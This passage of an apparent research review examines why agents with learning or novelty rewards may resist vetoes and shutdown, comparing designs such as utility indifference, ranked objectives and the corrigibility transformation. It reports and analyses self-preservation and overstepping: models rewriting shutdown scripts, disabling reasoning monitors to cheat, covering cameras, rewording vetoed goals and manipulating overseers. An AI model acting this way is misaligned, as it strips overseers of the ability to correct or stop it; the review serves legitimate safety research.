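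The outcome also depends on how the reviewer reasons. Some people don't consider what they could infer from being asked. Garber and colleagues found that giving such a person more information can make the outcome worse, so the agent may gain by keeping that person less informed. An agent that did so might be helping, but it would come close to violating the second part of the definition of corrigibility.

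Acting without asking is good for the person in these games because the robot and the person have exactly the same payoff. A robot with Carey's sign error would also act without asking, so an owner who saw only that the robot didn't ask couldn't tell whether it had the error.

### If the agent can find out another way

In the off-switch game, the person's answer is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, use that source to learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act.

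A self-directed agent can also try the goal and see what happens. Suppose the robot could heat the pan briefly to find out whether the goal was bad, and that this would do 1 unit of harm instead of 6 if it was. Such a trial is worth $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 1 = 2.5$. Asking is worth 2.8, so the robot should ask unless asking lowers utility by more than 0.3. If a perfect simulation could reveal $U$ without any harm, the robot would gain nothing by asking, even though it cared only about the owner's utility.

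A learning-progress reward also encourages trying things out, so with a mixed objective the robot would have two reasons to try something rather than ask a question.

### How a veto differs from a shutdown

Most of this theory concerns a single decision to shut the agent down. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) focuses on that case partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. An agent keeps running after one of its goals is vetoed, so it could still resist later corrections.

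If the robot that earns learning progress can fall back on a goal worth $b$, it loses only $0.3 \times (4 - b)$ from the vetoes on the pan. If that goal is sorting the cutlery, worth 3, the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.3. This also limits what the robot would give up to avoid a veto.

But the robot also has more room to substitute, for example by warming the skillet.

A robot that cares about $U$ should treat the veto as evidence about the skillet too. Let $s$ be the probability that the owner's reason for the veto also applies to the skillet, and suppose warming the skillet is worth −6 if it does and +4 if not. Warming it without asking is then worth $4 - 10s$ on average, while asking first is worth $4(1 - s)$, which is never lower. So the robot should ask again, or drop the goal if the trouble of asking outweighs the possible gain. This is the best argument that uncertainty protects against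 near-synonyms, because it doesn't rely on a list of forbidden wordings. But the robot still has to estimate $s$ sensibly. If it wrongly thinks the owner dislikes only that particular pan, it will expect little benefit from asking.

Carey and Everitt give three conditions that together guarantee an agent does no harm on average. The agent must be *obedient*, always shutting down when asked. It must ensure that the person is *vigilant*, requesting a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse on average. And it must be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on average. Without the last condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

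All three apply to vetoes, but obedience needs a broader definition. In their running example, a chatbot trained to prolong conversations could respond to a shutdown request by opening a new window and carrying on. Their model counts the agent as shut down only if any subagents have stopped as well. Similarly, a robot obeys a veto only if it doesn't bring about the forbidden outcome through any goal, including a reworded one. Caution matters if the robot starts before it asks, because a refusal is more dangerous once the robot has filled the pan with hot oil.

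*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. The value of a veto, however, depends entirely on the goal it blocks, so the agent has to learn much more about what the person wants.

### The Veto Variable

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) analyses the opposite case, an agent whose goal is settled. "Settled" here means that the agent doesn't expect a human override to reveal anything about its goal or to catch a mistake in how it pursues that goal.

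If $v$ is the probability that people will intervene and $L$ is the average loss when they do, such an agent expects to achieve

$$X^* - d, \qquad d = vL$$

where $X^*$ is what it would expect to achieve without interventions. Overrides therefore count as a cost, whatever the goal is. For the robot that earned learning progress from the pan, $X^* = 4$, $v = 0.3$ and $L = 4$, so $d = 1.2$, the same loss as before.

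The claim has further conditions. Achieving the goal must require the agent to keep running, with the same goal, for some time. It must be possible to achieve the goal without human welfare being part of it. People's ability to intervene, the resources they supply and the severity of their interventions must stay the same as $v$ changes. Clark acknowledges that these conditions make the claim nearly true by definition.

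A cost isn't yet a reason to resist, because resistance may cost more. Clark compares four responses: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold the veto, and removing their power. The net gain from a response, compared with complying, is

$$R = q\Delta - c - p\,(d' - d)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the attempt works, $\Delta$ is what the agent recovers if it does, and $c$ is what the agent loses by trying. The attempt provokes an intervention with probability $p$, in which case the agent loses $d'$.

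The same formula applies to rewording a goal. Suppose rewording works half of the time, recovers 1.0 when it does, and uses up 0.1 per attempt. With probability 0.2, the owner notices and forbids everything on the stove, and the robot loses 4. The net gain is $0.5 - 0.1 - 0.2 \times 2.8 = -0.16$, so the robot does better to comply. If the owner notices half as often, the gain becomes +0.12.

Clark's more original claim is about agents that do aim at human welfare. Such a goal rules out getting rid of people, but it may not rule out manipulating the few who hold the veto. If welfare adds up across a population, and manipulation harms only the people manipulated, the harm is a tiny share of the total. Clark estimates that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people oversee frontier AI. Under these assumptions, an agent whose goal covered everyone would be deterred from manipulation only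 when it gained less than about 2.5 millionths of what the goal could achieve. The assumptions are restrictive, and the result fails if manipulation is forbidden outright or if everyone loses when overseers lose control. The result also has little relevance to a household robot, because the person with the veto may be the only person whose welfare the robot considers.

#### The test on language models

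Clark also tested whether language models would reach the first claim on their own. Clark gave eight models from different developers the premises in neutral language and asked them to work out what followed. The scoring rules, which Clark published before running the models, required an answer to conclude that possible overrides lower the expected achievement of the goal, that this doesn't depend on what the goal is, and that the agent therefore has a reason to make overrides less likely or less damaging.

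In a pilot, none of the eight answers met all three criteria, mainly because the scoring rules required an explicit remark that the goal's content didn't matter. Three models also stopped before the last step because the prompt described the override as outside the agent's control. Clark revised the prompt and the scoring, then collected 79 answers, about ten from each model. Six of the eight models met all three criteria in most of their answers. Of the 79 answers, 76 included the first conclusion, 78 the second and 60 the third.

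The test shows that current models can follow the argument when given its premises, including the premise that overrides have no corrective value. It provides no evidence that any model holds that premise or acts on it. A single AI model scored the answers, and at least one model's result was lower because some of its answers were cut off.

#### What Clark concedes

Clark accepts that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and correctly sees people as the source of that goal. For such an agent, the off-switch result holds and the veto is valuable. Whether trained systems tend to be settled or uncertain about their goals is an open question. Clark calls the view that most are settled a conjecture with significant evidence against it.

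A learning-progress reward is a settled goal, because nothing it measures depends on what the owner wants. Telling the robot more about its owner therefore doesn't create the kind of uncertainty that might make it accept a veto. For that, its reward would have to depend on something that only the owner's answers could reveal.

The one exception is that an agent certain of its goal can still value having its mistakes caught. Suppose that in the bad cases heating the pan would damage the robot and reduce its later learning by $D$ units. Acting is then worth $4 - 0.3D$, and waiting is still worth 2.8. If $D$ is more than 4, the robot gains by waiting, even though its reward depends only on learning. This works only if the reward counts learning far enough ahead to include the loss, and only for vetoes that protect the robot, since a veto that protects the curtains would still only reduce its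 reward.

### When to ask and when to act

An agent that asks about every goal uses up its owner's attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a repeated choice by both sides. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
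|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposal goes ahead | The person can replace it or stop the agent |

The person can intervene only if the agent asks, so this model describes voluntary deference, which gives less protection than an enforced approval gate. The agent doesn't have to be uncertain about what the person wants. In the main version, the agent and the person receive the same reward, which falls after an unsafe action and falls slightly each time the agent asks or the person oversees.

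If oversight always prevents the harm, the agent should ask whenever the probability of harm times its size exceeds the combined loss from asking and overseeing. For a pan goal that might do 6 units of harm, with a combined loss of 0.3 units, the agent should ask when the chance of harm is above 5 per cent.

Overman and Bayati first tested the model on a grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal, then put lava across its usual route. The overseer didn't know the way to the goal and could only pick a random safe action. The agent and the overseer both learned by trial and error, and the rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15 per cent to zero. By the end, the agent asked the overseer at 28 per cent of steps.

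The larger test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock, and the user's instructions leave out something important. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned the roles of agent and person. On average, the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the simulated person oversaw at similar rates. The pair told risky situations from safe ones very well, but the researchers had built the risks and penalties into each scenario. Asking an attentive overseer also always prevented the harm, whereas real reviewers miss things, as Anthropic's testers did.

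The two sides can also settle into a worse arrangement, in which the person always trusts the agent and the agent never asks. If the person always trusts, asking changes nothing and leaves the agent worse off, so the agent does better to act. If the agent never asks, the person gains nothing by overseeing. Neither side can do better by changing alone, even in a dangerous situation. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement with the least possible oversight exists whenever safety is achievable, but they don't prove that learning will always find it. A robot whose owner has stopped reading its requests may therefore learn to stop sending them.

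An agent that asks too often can also reduce the benefit of oversight. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a case in which the agent asks about its good proposals as well as its doubtful ones. The person can't tell them apart and may stop both.

Overman and Bayati's main guarantee is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the person doesn't lose. This holds when both sides share the same reward, and under some weaker conditions. If each side also has a private reward of at most $\kappa$ per step, the person can lose up to

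$$\frac{4\kappa}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. A private learning reward of at most 0.1 per step, with the grid test's discount of 0.99, gives a limit of 40. One unsafe action in that test cost 50, so even a small reward for learning leaves the guarantee with little force.

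## Designs meant to remove the incentive

A reward for learning can give an agent a reason to avoid vetoes even if the agent also cares what its owner wants. Several designs are meant to remove that reason by changing the agent's reward or what counts in its training. Researchers developed nearly all of them for shutdown or reward tampering, so the kitchen examples here are hypothetical applications to vetoes, not test results.

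### Paying for the veto

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI watched by a person with a finger on a detonator. The AI would have a reason to seize the explosives or the person, unless its designers could make it indifferent to them. Later versions create this indifference by giving the agent, if someone stops it, the reward it would otherwise have earned.

After a veto, the compensating reward has to equal the learning progress the agent loses. The kitchen robot's learning progress averaged 0.17 per period before the veto on the pan and 0.09 afterwards, so the reward should be 0.08 per period.

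| Payment per period | Total with the veto | Total without it | What the robot gains by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 | Avoiding vetoes |
| 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Neither |
| 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 | Seeking vetoes |

An overpaid robot might propose heating the pan next to a child, just to get a refusal.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same pattern in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button that ends petrol production, after which it does best to build electric cars. It can also give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for a delay when an electric car built after the press earned 1.5, and for an earlier press when it earned 2.5. Of the values tested, 2 was the only one at which the agent did not lobby.

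With learning progress, the right payment also changes over time. Suppose the robot's progress on the pan would by now have fallen from 0.25 to 0.10. Without the veto it would average 0.093, so the right payment is only 0.003, and a robot that still gets 0.08 gains by seeking vetoes. Nobody can observe this decline, because the robot no longer practises with the pan. The designer has to rely on a prediction, and MAGELLAN's predicted success rates for unfamiliar goals were off by 0.11 on average, more than the whole payment. (Some of that error would cancel, since learning progress is the difference between two predictions.)

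In Holtman's solution, which builds on Armstrong's later work, the agent calculates the compensating reward itself when someone presses the button. It subtracts its estimate of the value of what follows the press from its estimate of the value of carrying on as before. With this rule, the simulated agent didn't lobby, no matter how effective lobbying would have been. The rule works even if the estimates are wrong, because the agent would use the same ones to decide whether the press was worth avoiding. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, likewise stress that the calculation must use the agent's model of the world, even if the model is wrong. But a proposer that only learns which tasks earn high reward, as in Absolute Zero, has no long-run forecast on which to base these estimates.

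The compensating reward also covers only the loss from the veto. In one of Holtman's simulations, disabling the button happened to raise that step's production by 1 per cent, which was enough to make the agent either disable the button or press it. Similarly, the kitchen robot could earn a novelty reward by throwing a tea towel over the camera. Carey also found that if the compensating reward matches only what the agent expects once it has reached the point where someone can stop it, the agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids that point.

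Even perfect compensation for a veto doesn't discourage the robot from using near-synonyms of the vetoed goal. If "warm the skillet" gets past the filter, the robot averages 0.163 from practice and still receives the 0.08 compensation, which together are more than it got before the veto. The designer could instead top up the robot's reward to exactly 0.17, whatever it practises. That removes the gain from the skillet, but the robot would then get the same reward for standing still as for sorting the cutlery.

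Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another version that could help. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to adults and later earns reward for selling drinks to people who wear one, so it starts giving wristbands to everybody. The fix is to base the drinks reward on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card.

The kitchen robot's reward could similarly depend on whether its owner would have vetoed the goal after seeing a plain description of it, with the camera uncovered. The robot would then gain nothing from evasive wording or a tea towel over the camera. However, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method doesn't suit people who want actual control, because the reward depends on a hypothetical decision. If the system wrongly predicts that the owner would approve of the skillet, the owner's real refusal doesn't change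 the reward.

### Acting as if no veto will come

A learning method that leaves vetoes out of its estimates, as Q-learning can, needs no compensating reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the general aim "effective disbelief", where the agent behaves as if some event could never happen. One way to achieve this is to give the agent the same fixed reward whenever the event occurs. For example, if an agent gets the same reward for every bet when a coin lands heads, it will bet as if the coin always lands tails. Their method applies to events whose probability the agent can't influence. A power cut might qualify, but an owner's veto often won't, because the robot's choice of words can affect how likely the veto is.

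The drawback of ignoring vetoes is that the agent keeps proposing forbidden goals. If half of a proposer's next 1,000 goals involve the pan and each refusal takes ten seconds, the owner spends about 83 minutes refusing them and, like Anthropic's testers, may become less careful. The system can automatically reject exact repeats, but this doesn't catch rewordings.

An agent that disregards a possible veto also has no reason to prepare for one. Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference leads to this, because until an instruction arrives, the agent plans as if it will be allowed to continue. It may even build other agents that don't obey shutdown commands. A kitchen robot designed this way might fill the pan with oil before asking, or start a second robot that never receives the owner's vetoes.

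Causal indifference, a later variant, has the agent plan for both the instruction coming and not coming, while ignoring its own influence on which happens. The agent then prepares to obey without trying to prevent or provoke the instruction. But it still has no incentive to keep its owner properly informed, so the owner might approve a goal because they lack information.

### Ranking the objectives

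Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that the problem comes from putting everything into one reward. He proved that no agent maximising a single reward can be fully corrigible across a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutting down earns zero for ever, a tampering action permanently replaces the reward with a very high constant, and some states that people consider catastrophic still earn a positive reward. The agent can therefore earn more by staying in a catastrophic state than by shutting down, and more still by tampering.

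A learning-progress robot is in a similar position because it learns nothing while switched off, can learn from a dangerous burner, and might be able to fool its success check. The proof covers the class of environments as a whole, so it doesn't rule out a reward that works in one particular kitchen.

Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate scores, in this order of priority:

1. Deferring to the person.
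2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding large or irreversible effects.
5. Doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. In the single-decision version, it scores +1 for deference if it waits for an answer and −1 if it acts without one. Failing to wait therefore costs $2\alpha_1$. The truthfulness score can change by at most 2, the impact score by at most 1, and the task score by at most $2B$, where $B$ is the largest possible task reward, positive or negative. The agent always waits if

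$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$$

In the earlier off-switch example, the robot that earned learning progress lost 1.2 by waiting. A deference score with a weight above 0.6 would reverse its choice. But the weight must exceed the gain from any goal the robot might think of, so the task reward needs an upper limit. Learning progress from a single attempt has such a limit, but novelty reward can accumulate indefinitely over a robot's long life.

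*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* makes a related argument for an infinite gap between the utility of obeying a shutdown command and the utility of the task. If the two are added together, a large enough task utility can outweigh obedience. Obedience should therefore take lexical priority, which means that task utility matters only when choosing between equally obedient options. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because no amount of the lower one adds up to any of the higher one. The priority also has to depend on the instruction, since the agent should shut down only when someone asks. Nayebi's finite weights lead to the same choices as long as the task reward stays within its limit.

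A very high priority also has a drawback. In Holtman's simulation, a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the agent's reward function raised the bribe the agent would accept for such a change from about 6 petrol cars to about 5,000. But Holtman warns that an agent with too large a penalty would spend heavily on protection against giant meteorites and pay off anyone who made even a barely credible threat to change its reward function. Similarly, a kitchen robot that gave strict priority to keeping the burner off might refuse to open a nearby drawer in case its arm knocked the dial.

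Nayebi's agent also waits for permission whenever it can. The owner therefore sees "warm the skillet" as well as "heat the pan" and can refuse both, which makes this one of the few designs that deal with substitution. The owner still has to recognise the substitute goal, possibly after thousands of earlier requests. Nayebi shows that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome. To guarantee one, he also relies on Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

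The guarantee weakens when the agent has to learn its scores. Suppose the five weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the task reward is at most 1, every irreversible action gets the full impact penalty, and the agent plans perfectly. If the combined score is never off by more than 0.01, Nayebi's bound on the probability of a safety failure is about 9 per cent. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies the error. The 0.01 limit has to hold for every unusual wording too, so a single pan goal that the system badly misjudges would break the assumption.

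### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent that lacks some preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reassesses the proposal and the theorems behind it. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Most of the assumptions are standard principles of consistent choice, but a more specific one is that the agent doesn't care about interference with the button in itself, only about what follows. Thornley also argued that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other.

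His solution is an agent with preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of what the agent does and what happens. It can prefer one way of spending two hours to another, but it has no preference between running for two hours and running for five. It therefore shouldn't give anything up to postpone a shutdown.

Thornley and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid games. The reward encouraged the agents to choose at random between the available lengths and to collect as many coins as they could within each. The agents came close to the best possible result on both measures.

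Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it has found and still drop it when told to. Similarly, a request can change what an agent expects to happen, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may value obeying for its own sake. This is a good reason not to apply the theorem to every AI system, but its assumptions fit the kitchen robot fairly well, because a reward for learning progress has no term for the owner's wishes.

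Thorstad's other objection is that the design reduces performance. In one grid, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while Thornley's agent does so only about half the time. It would still choose at random if the longer game offered a thousand coins. This loss is intended when the extra time comes from delaying a shutdown, but it is harder to defend when the extra time comes from something harmless, such as the robot recharging its battery.

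Hudson (2025) adds in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as a certainty. It does so because it compares long trajectories only with other long ones, however unlikely they are.

The bigger problem is that a veto doesn't change how long the agent runs. If progress stayed steady for ten periods, a robot that obeyed the veto on the pan would earn 0.9 in total, while one that spent the first period covering the camera would earn 1.53. Both trajectories last ten periods, so Thornley's agent can prefer the second.

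A designer could try to extend the idea by removing all preferences between trajectories with different vetoes. The robot would then have no reason to give anything up for a future without the veto. But it could still prefer warming the skillet to sorting the cutlery, because the same veto applies in both cases.

### Judging one goal while pursuing another

If an agent can influence a person's rating of its action, training may reward it for influencing the rating rather than for acting well. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, prevent this by having the person rate a different action from the one the agent carries out. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, performs one and asks about the other. Training uses the rating only to make the action it asked about more or less likely. The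 rating is for the action's overall merit, so the agent doesn't add up rewards from later steps.

Suppose the kitchen robot's proposer is equally likely to generate "stack the plates", which the owner rates 0.5, and "cover the camera", which the owner rates 0. Once the camera is covered, every rating is 1 point too high.

| Goal that gets the rating | Rating if the robot carries out the same goal | Average rating if it draws the two separately |
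|---|---|---|
| Stack the plates | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cover the camera | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With separate draws, the robot covers the camera half the time whichever goal the owner rates. Both averages therefore rise by 0.5, and the average for the plates remains higher. Uesato and colleagues proved that a policy-gradient method (the usual kind for language models) with separate draws makes the same update on average as it would without tampering, provided tampering changes every rating by the same amount.

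The idea was tested in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
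| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval without later rewards, and separate draws removed the rest of the excess tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to get past the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time. The results average only two runs of each method, and the approval came from a trained network with access to the true rewards, not from a person.

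This method protects a veto if the robot covers the camera, but not if it words a goal so that the filter overrates it. If a filter overrates "warm the skillet" because it misses the hazard, the error affects only that goal's rating, so separate draws don't cancel it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that an action that raises only its own rating violates the method's assumption. The method also replaces the learning reward with approval, so the rater has to judge how much the robot would learn from a goal.

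### Rewarding only some effects

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) keep the original reward but count only some of the ways an action can raise it. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. When the system evaluates an action, it assumes the delicate part develops as it would have under some default behaviour.

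In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way of the short route, and the agent could push them into the river. If the person's position is classed as delicate, the system evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing them therefore gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short route.

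The kitchen robot's designer could mark the camera as delicate. Covering it would then earn 0 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 over three periods, because the system assumes that the filter still works. Leaving it uncovered would earn 0.27.

This doesn't affect the skillet goal, whose reward has nothing to do with the camera. But the designer could also mark the burner as delicate, with "off" as the default. Heating the pan and warming the skillet would then both earn no reward if they depended on turning the burner on. This is one of the more promising designs against substitution because it applies to the means of reaching a goal, however the proposer words that goal.

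The method removes only the motive. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that an agent with no wish to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. In a simulated recommendation system, their method reduced the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, because people grew more interested in whatever they saw. A burner is not very stable either, since one careless movement can turn it on. A robot that found it already on could also use it, just as the agent uses the short route after an accident. The designer also needs a simulation or strong assumptions to work out what would have happened by default, because experiments generally can't show this over several steps.

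### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse a change to its goal. An agent that can simply refuse has no reason to spend effort on preventing the request. The system then estimates how much each action would earn under the original goal if the agent did refuse, and pays that amount as soon as the agent chooses the action. It adds a small bonus, $\delta$, if the agent accepts changes:

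$$R_C = Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accepts}]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. The agent doesn't count later rewards, so it doesn't gain by preserving its goal.

Suppose the kitchen robot's owner is about to veto the pan, and covering the camera would prevent the veto. The values below cover three periods, with a bonus of 0.01.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
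|---|---|---|
| Practise as usual and refuse the veto | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Practise as usual and accept the veto | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Cover the camera, refusing any veto | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Cover the camera, accepting any veto | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The transformation makes accepting the veto the agent's best choice instead of its worst. Hudson proved that it makes nearly any goal corrigible, without reducing performance as long as nobody requests a change. In a grid game with an authorised and an unauthorised shutdown signal, an agent trained this way usually behaved as intended, while agents trained with other methods almost never did.

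Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts, without any training. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 per cent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1.0 per cent with the transformed goal. Hudson intended the transformation to prevent this interference without changing the underlying behaviour, and the models still tried to cheat in 92.2 per cent of cases, compared with 87.0 per cent under the ordinary goal.

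A veto on a goal would probably work the same way. The robot would accept an update that removed "heat the pan" and then follow the updated goal, but it would still warm the skillet if that goal rewarded doing so. Hudson also notes that the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when it gives up nothing to do so. Choosing a different word is one such case, because it doesn't take a period of practice as covering the camera does.

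### Interference and substitution

The table lists interference with the veto, such as covering the camera, separately from using a near-synonym. It covers only the agent's incentives. A fixed language model could still write "warm the skillet" by accident under any of these designs.

| Design | Does it remove the reason to interfere? | Does it remove the reason to use a near-synonym? |
|---|---|---|
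| Payment for the lost reward | Yes, if the payment matches the agent's own estimate | No |
| Reward based on the owner's predicted answer | Yes | Yes, if the prediction is right |
| Learning that ignores vetoes | Yes | Yes, but the agent keeps proposing the original goal |
| Ranked objectives | They outweigh it | They outweigh it, if the owner sees every goal and recognises the hazard |
| Preferences only between equal lengths | For shutdown, but not for vetoes | No |
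| Decoupled approval | Yes, if tampering raises all ratings equally | No, if the wording misleads the rater |
| Path-specific objective, camera delicate | Yes | No |
| Path-specific objective, burner delicate | Yes, for goals that need the burner turned on | Yes, for the same goals |
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes, if interference has a cost | No |

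## What language-model agents do after a refusal or a stop order

The theory describes what training should favour, but it doesn't predict how a particular language model will react to a stop order. Several groups have tested this by recording what agents do, whereas Clark asked models to reason about overrides. In all of these tests, people had assigned the agent's task, and no agent earned reward for learning progress or novelty. The results are therefore evidence about how persistently agents try to finish tasks they have started, and they don't settle the argument about intrinsic reward.

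### Three reasons for carrying on

Suppose the kitchen robot's owner tells it to heat soup, then tells it to stop, and the robot carries on. It might be trying to finish the job and treating the order as one more obstacle, like a stuck drawer. It might have misread the order, for example by taking it as a reason to hurry or by doubting that it came from the owner. Or it might be protecting its goal from correction, in which case it would also try to keep the owner from changing the goal later.

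Chin (2026) points out in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that persistence makes an agent useful on long projects but becomes a problem when the agent treats a person's intervention as something to overcome. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for something closer to goal protection, where a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, for instance to protect another model.

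A single episode rarely shows which explanation is right, but changing the test can help:

| Change to the test | Persistence | Misreading | Goal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner says that the order outranks the job | Stops, if it gives instructions more weight than the job | Stops | May still resist |
| The order comes after the job is finished | Stops | Stops | May still resist |
| The owner announces a change to later jobs only | Accepts it | Accepts it | Resists it |

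The change to later jobs would be the most informative to test, because an agent that is only trying to finish the soup gains nothing by resisting it. Researchers have mostly tested the other two changes.

### Shutdown during a maths task

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from Palisade Research, describes the best-known test. A model uses the command line of an isolated computer to solve a short series of arithmetic problems, and must submit all the answers at the end. Partway through, it receives a warning that asking for the next problem will shut the machine down. The model can ask anyway and leave the task unfinished, or it can interfere, for example by rewriting the shutdown script.

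Chin reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow a shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Munirathinam (2026) reports in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* that the full study included more than 100,000 trials, and that some models interfered up to 97 per cent of the time even when told to allow a shutdown.

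Models also interfered more often when they learned that they would never run again. This may reflect self-preservation, but persistence with the maths problems would also explain it, because a model that never runs again can't go back to them.

### Were the instructions ambiguous?

The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that this conflict explains the behaviour. The team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 times in each condition.

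| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown ordered only after the task was finished | 100% |

These figures aren't comparable with Palisade's, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so a model that tried to submit its answers early failed even if it never touched the script. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions.

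Gemini's written reasoning contained signs of both persistence and misreading. In every run where it disobeyed the instruction to allow a shutdown, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle.

Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the interference but did not eliminate it. When Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording, it worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. Small differences in wording evidently matter a great deal, which is worrying for an owner who has to write the instructions. Chin reports that Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time under Palisade's stricter wording. Google DeepMind did not test Grok, so the case that ambiguous instructions explain the interference is much stronger for some models than for others.

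A one-week project on the blog of BlueDot, which ran the research sprint behind it, repeated the test with o4-mini. With Palisade's instructions, the model interfered in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in the original study. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it never did. (Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent.)

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that the effect of clear instructions doesn't show that ambiguity was the cause. A model might infer that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, yet give more weight to an explicit instruction. The instruction would then fix that case, but the same reasoning would remain in every case the instructions didn't cover. Another commenter replied that the unfinished task is enough to explain the results, without a general tendency towards self-preservation.

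The objection is right that clearer instructions can't distinguish misreading from weak persistence, because the model would stop under either explanation. The results still count against a strong drive to protect a goal or to survive, because the models accepted even being wiped and replaced. But Gemini often suspected a trick, so it may not have taken the threat seriously.

### Stop orders during ordinary work

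A maths puzzle with a shutdown script is an unusual situation, and models may recognise it from their training data. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead turn ordinary records of agents' work into tests. They cut a record off, insert a stop request and ask a model to continue.

The study used 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and programming agents). With seven models, six versions of the request and ten insertion points per task, there were 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature on the request. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

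Non-compliance was fairly rare, at 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. It was far more common in separate runs where the request was plain text with no signature to check. The team also planted 32 fake stop orders per model in files and query results that the agent read while working, and stopping was the wrong response to these.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted order |
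|---|---|---|---|
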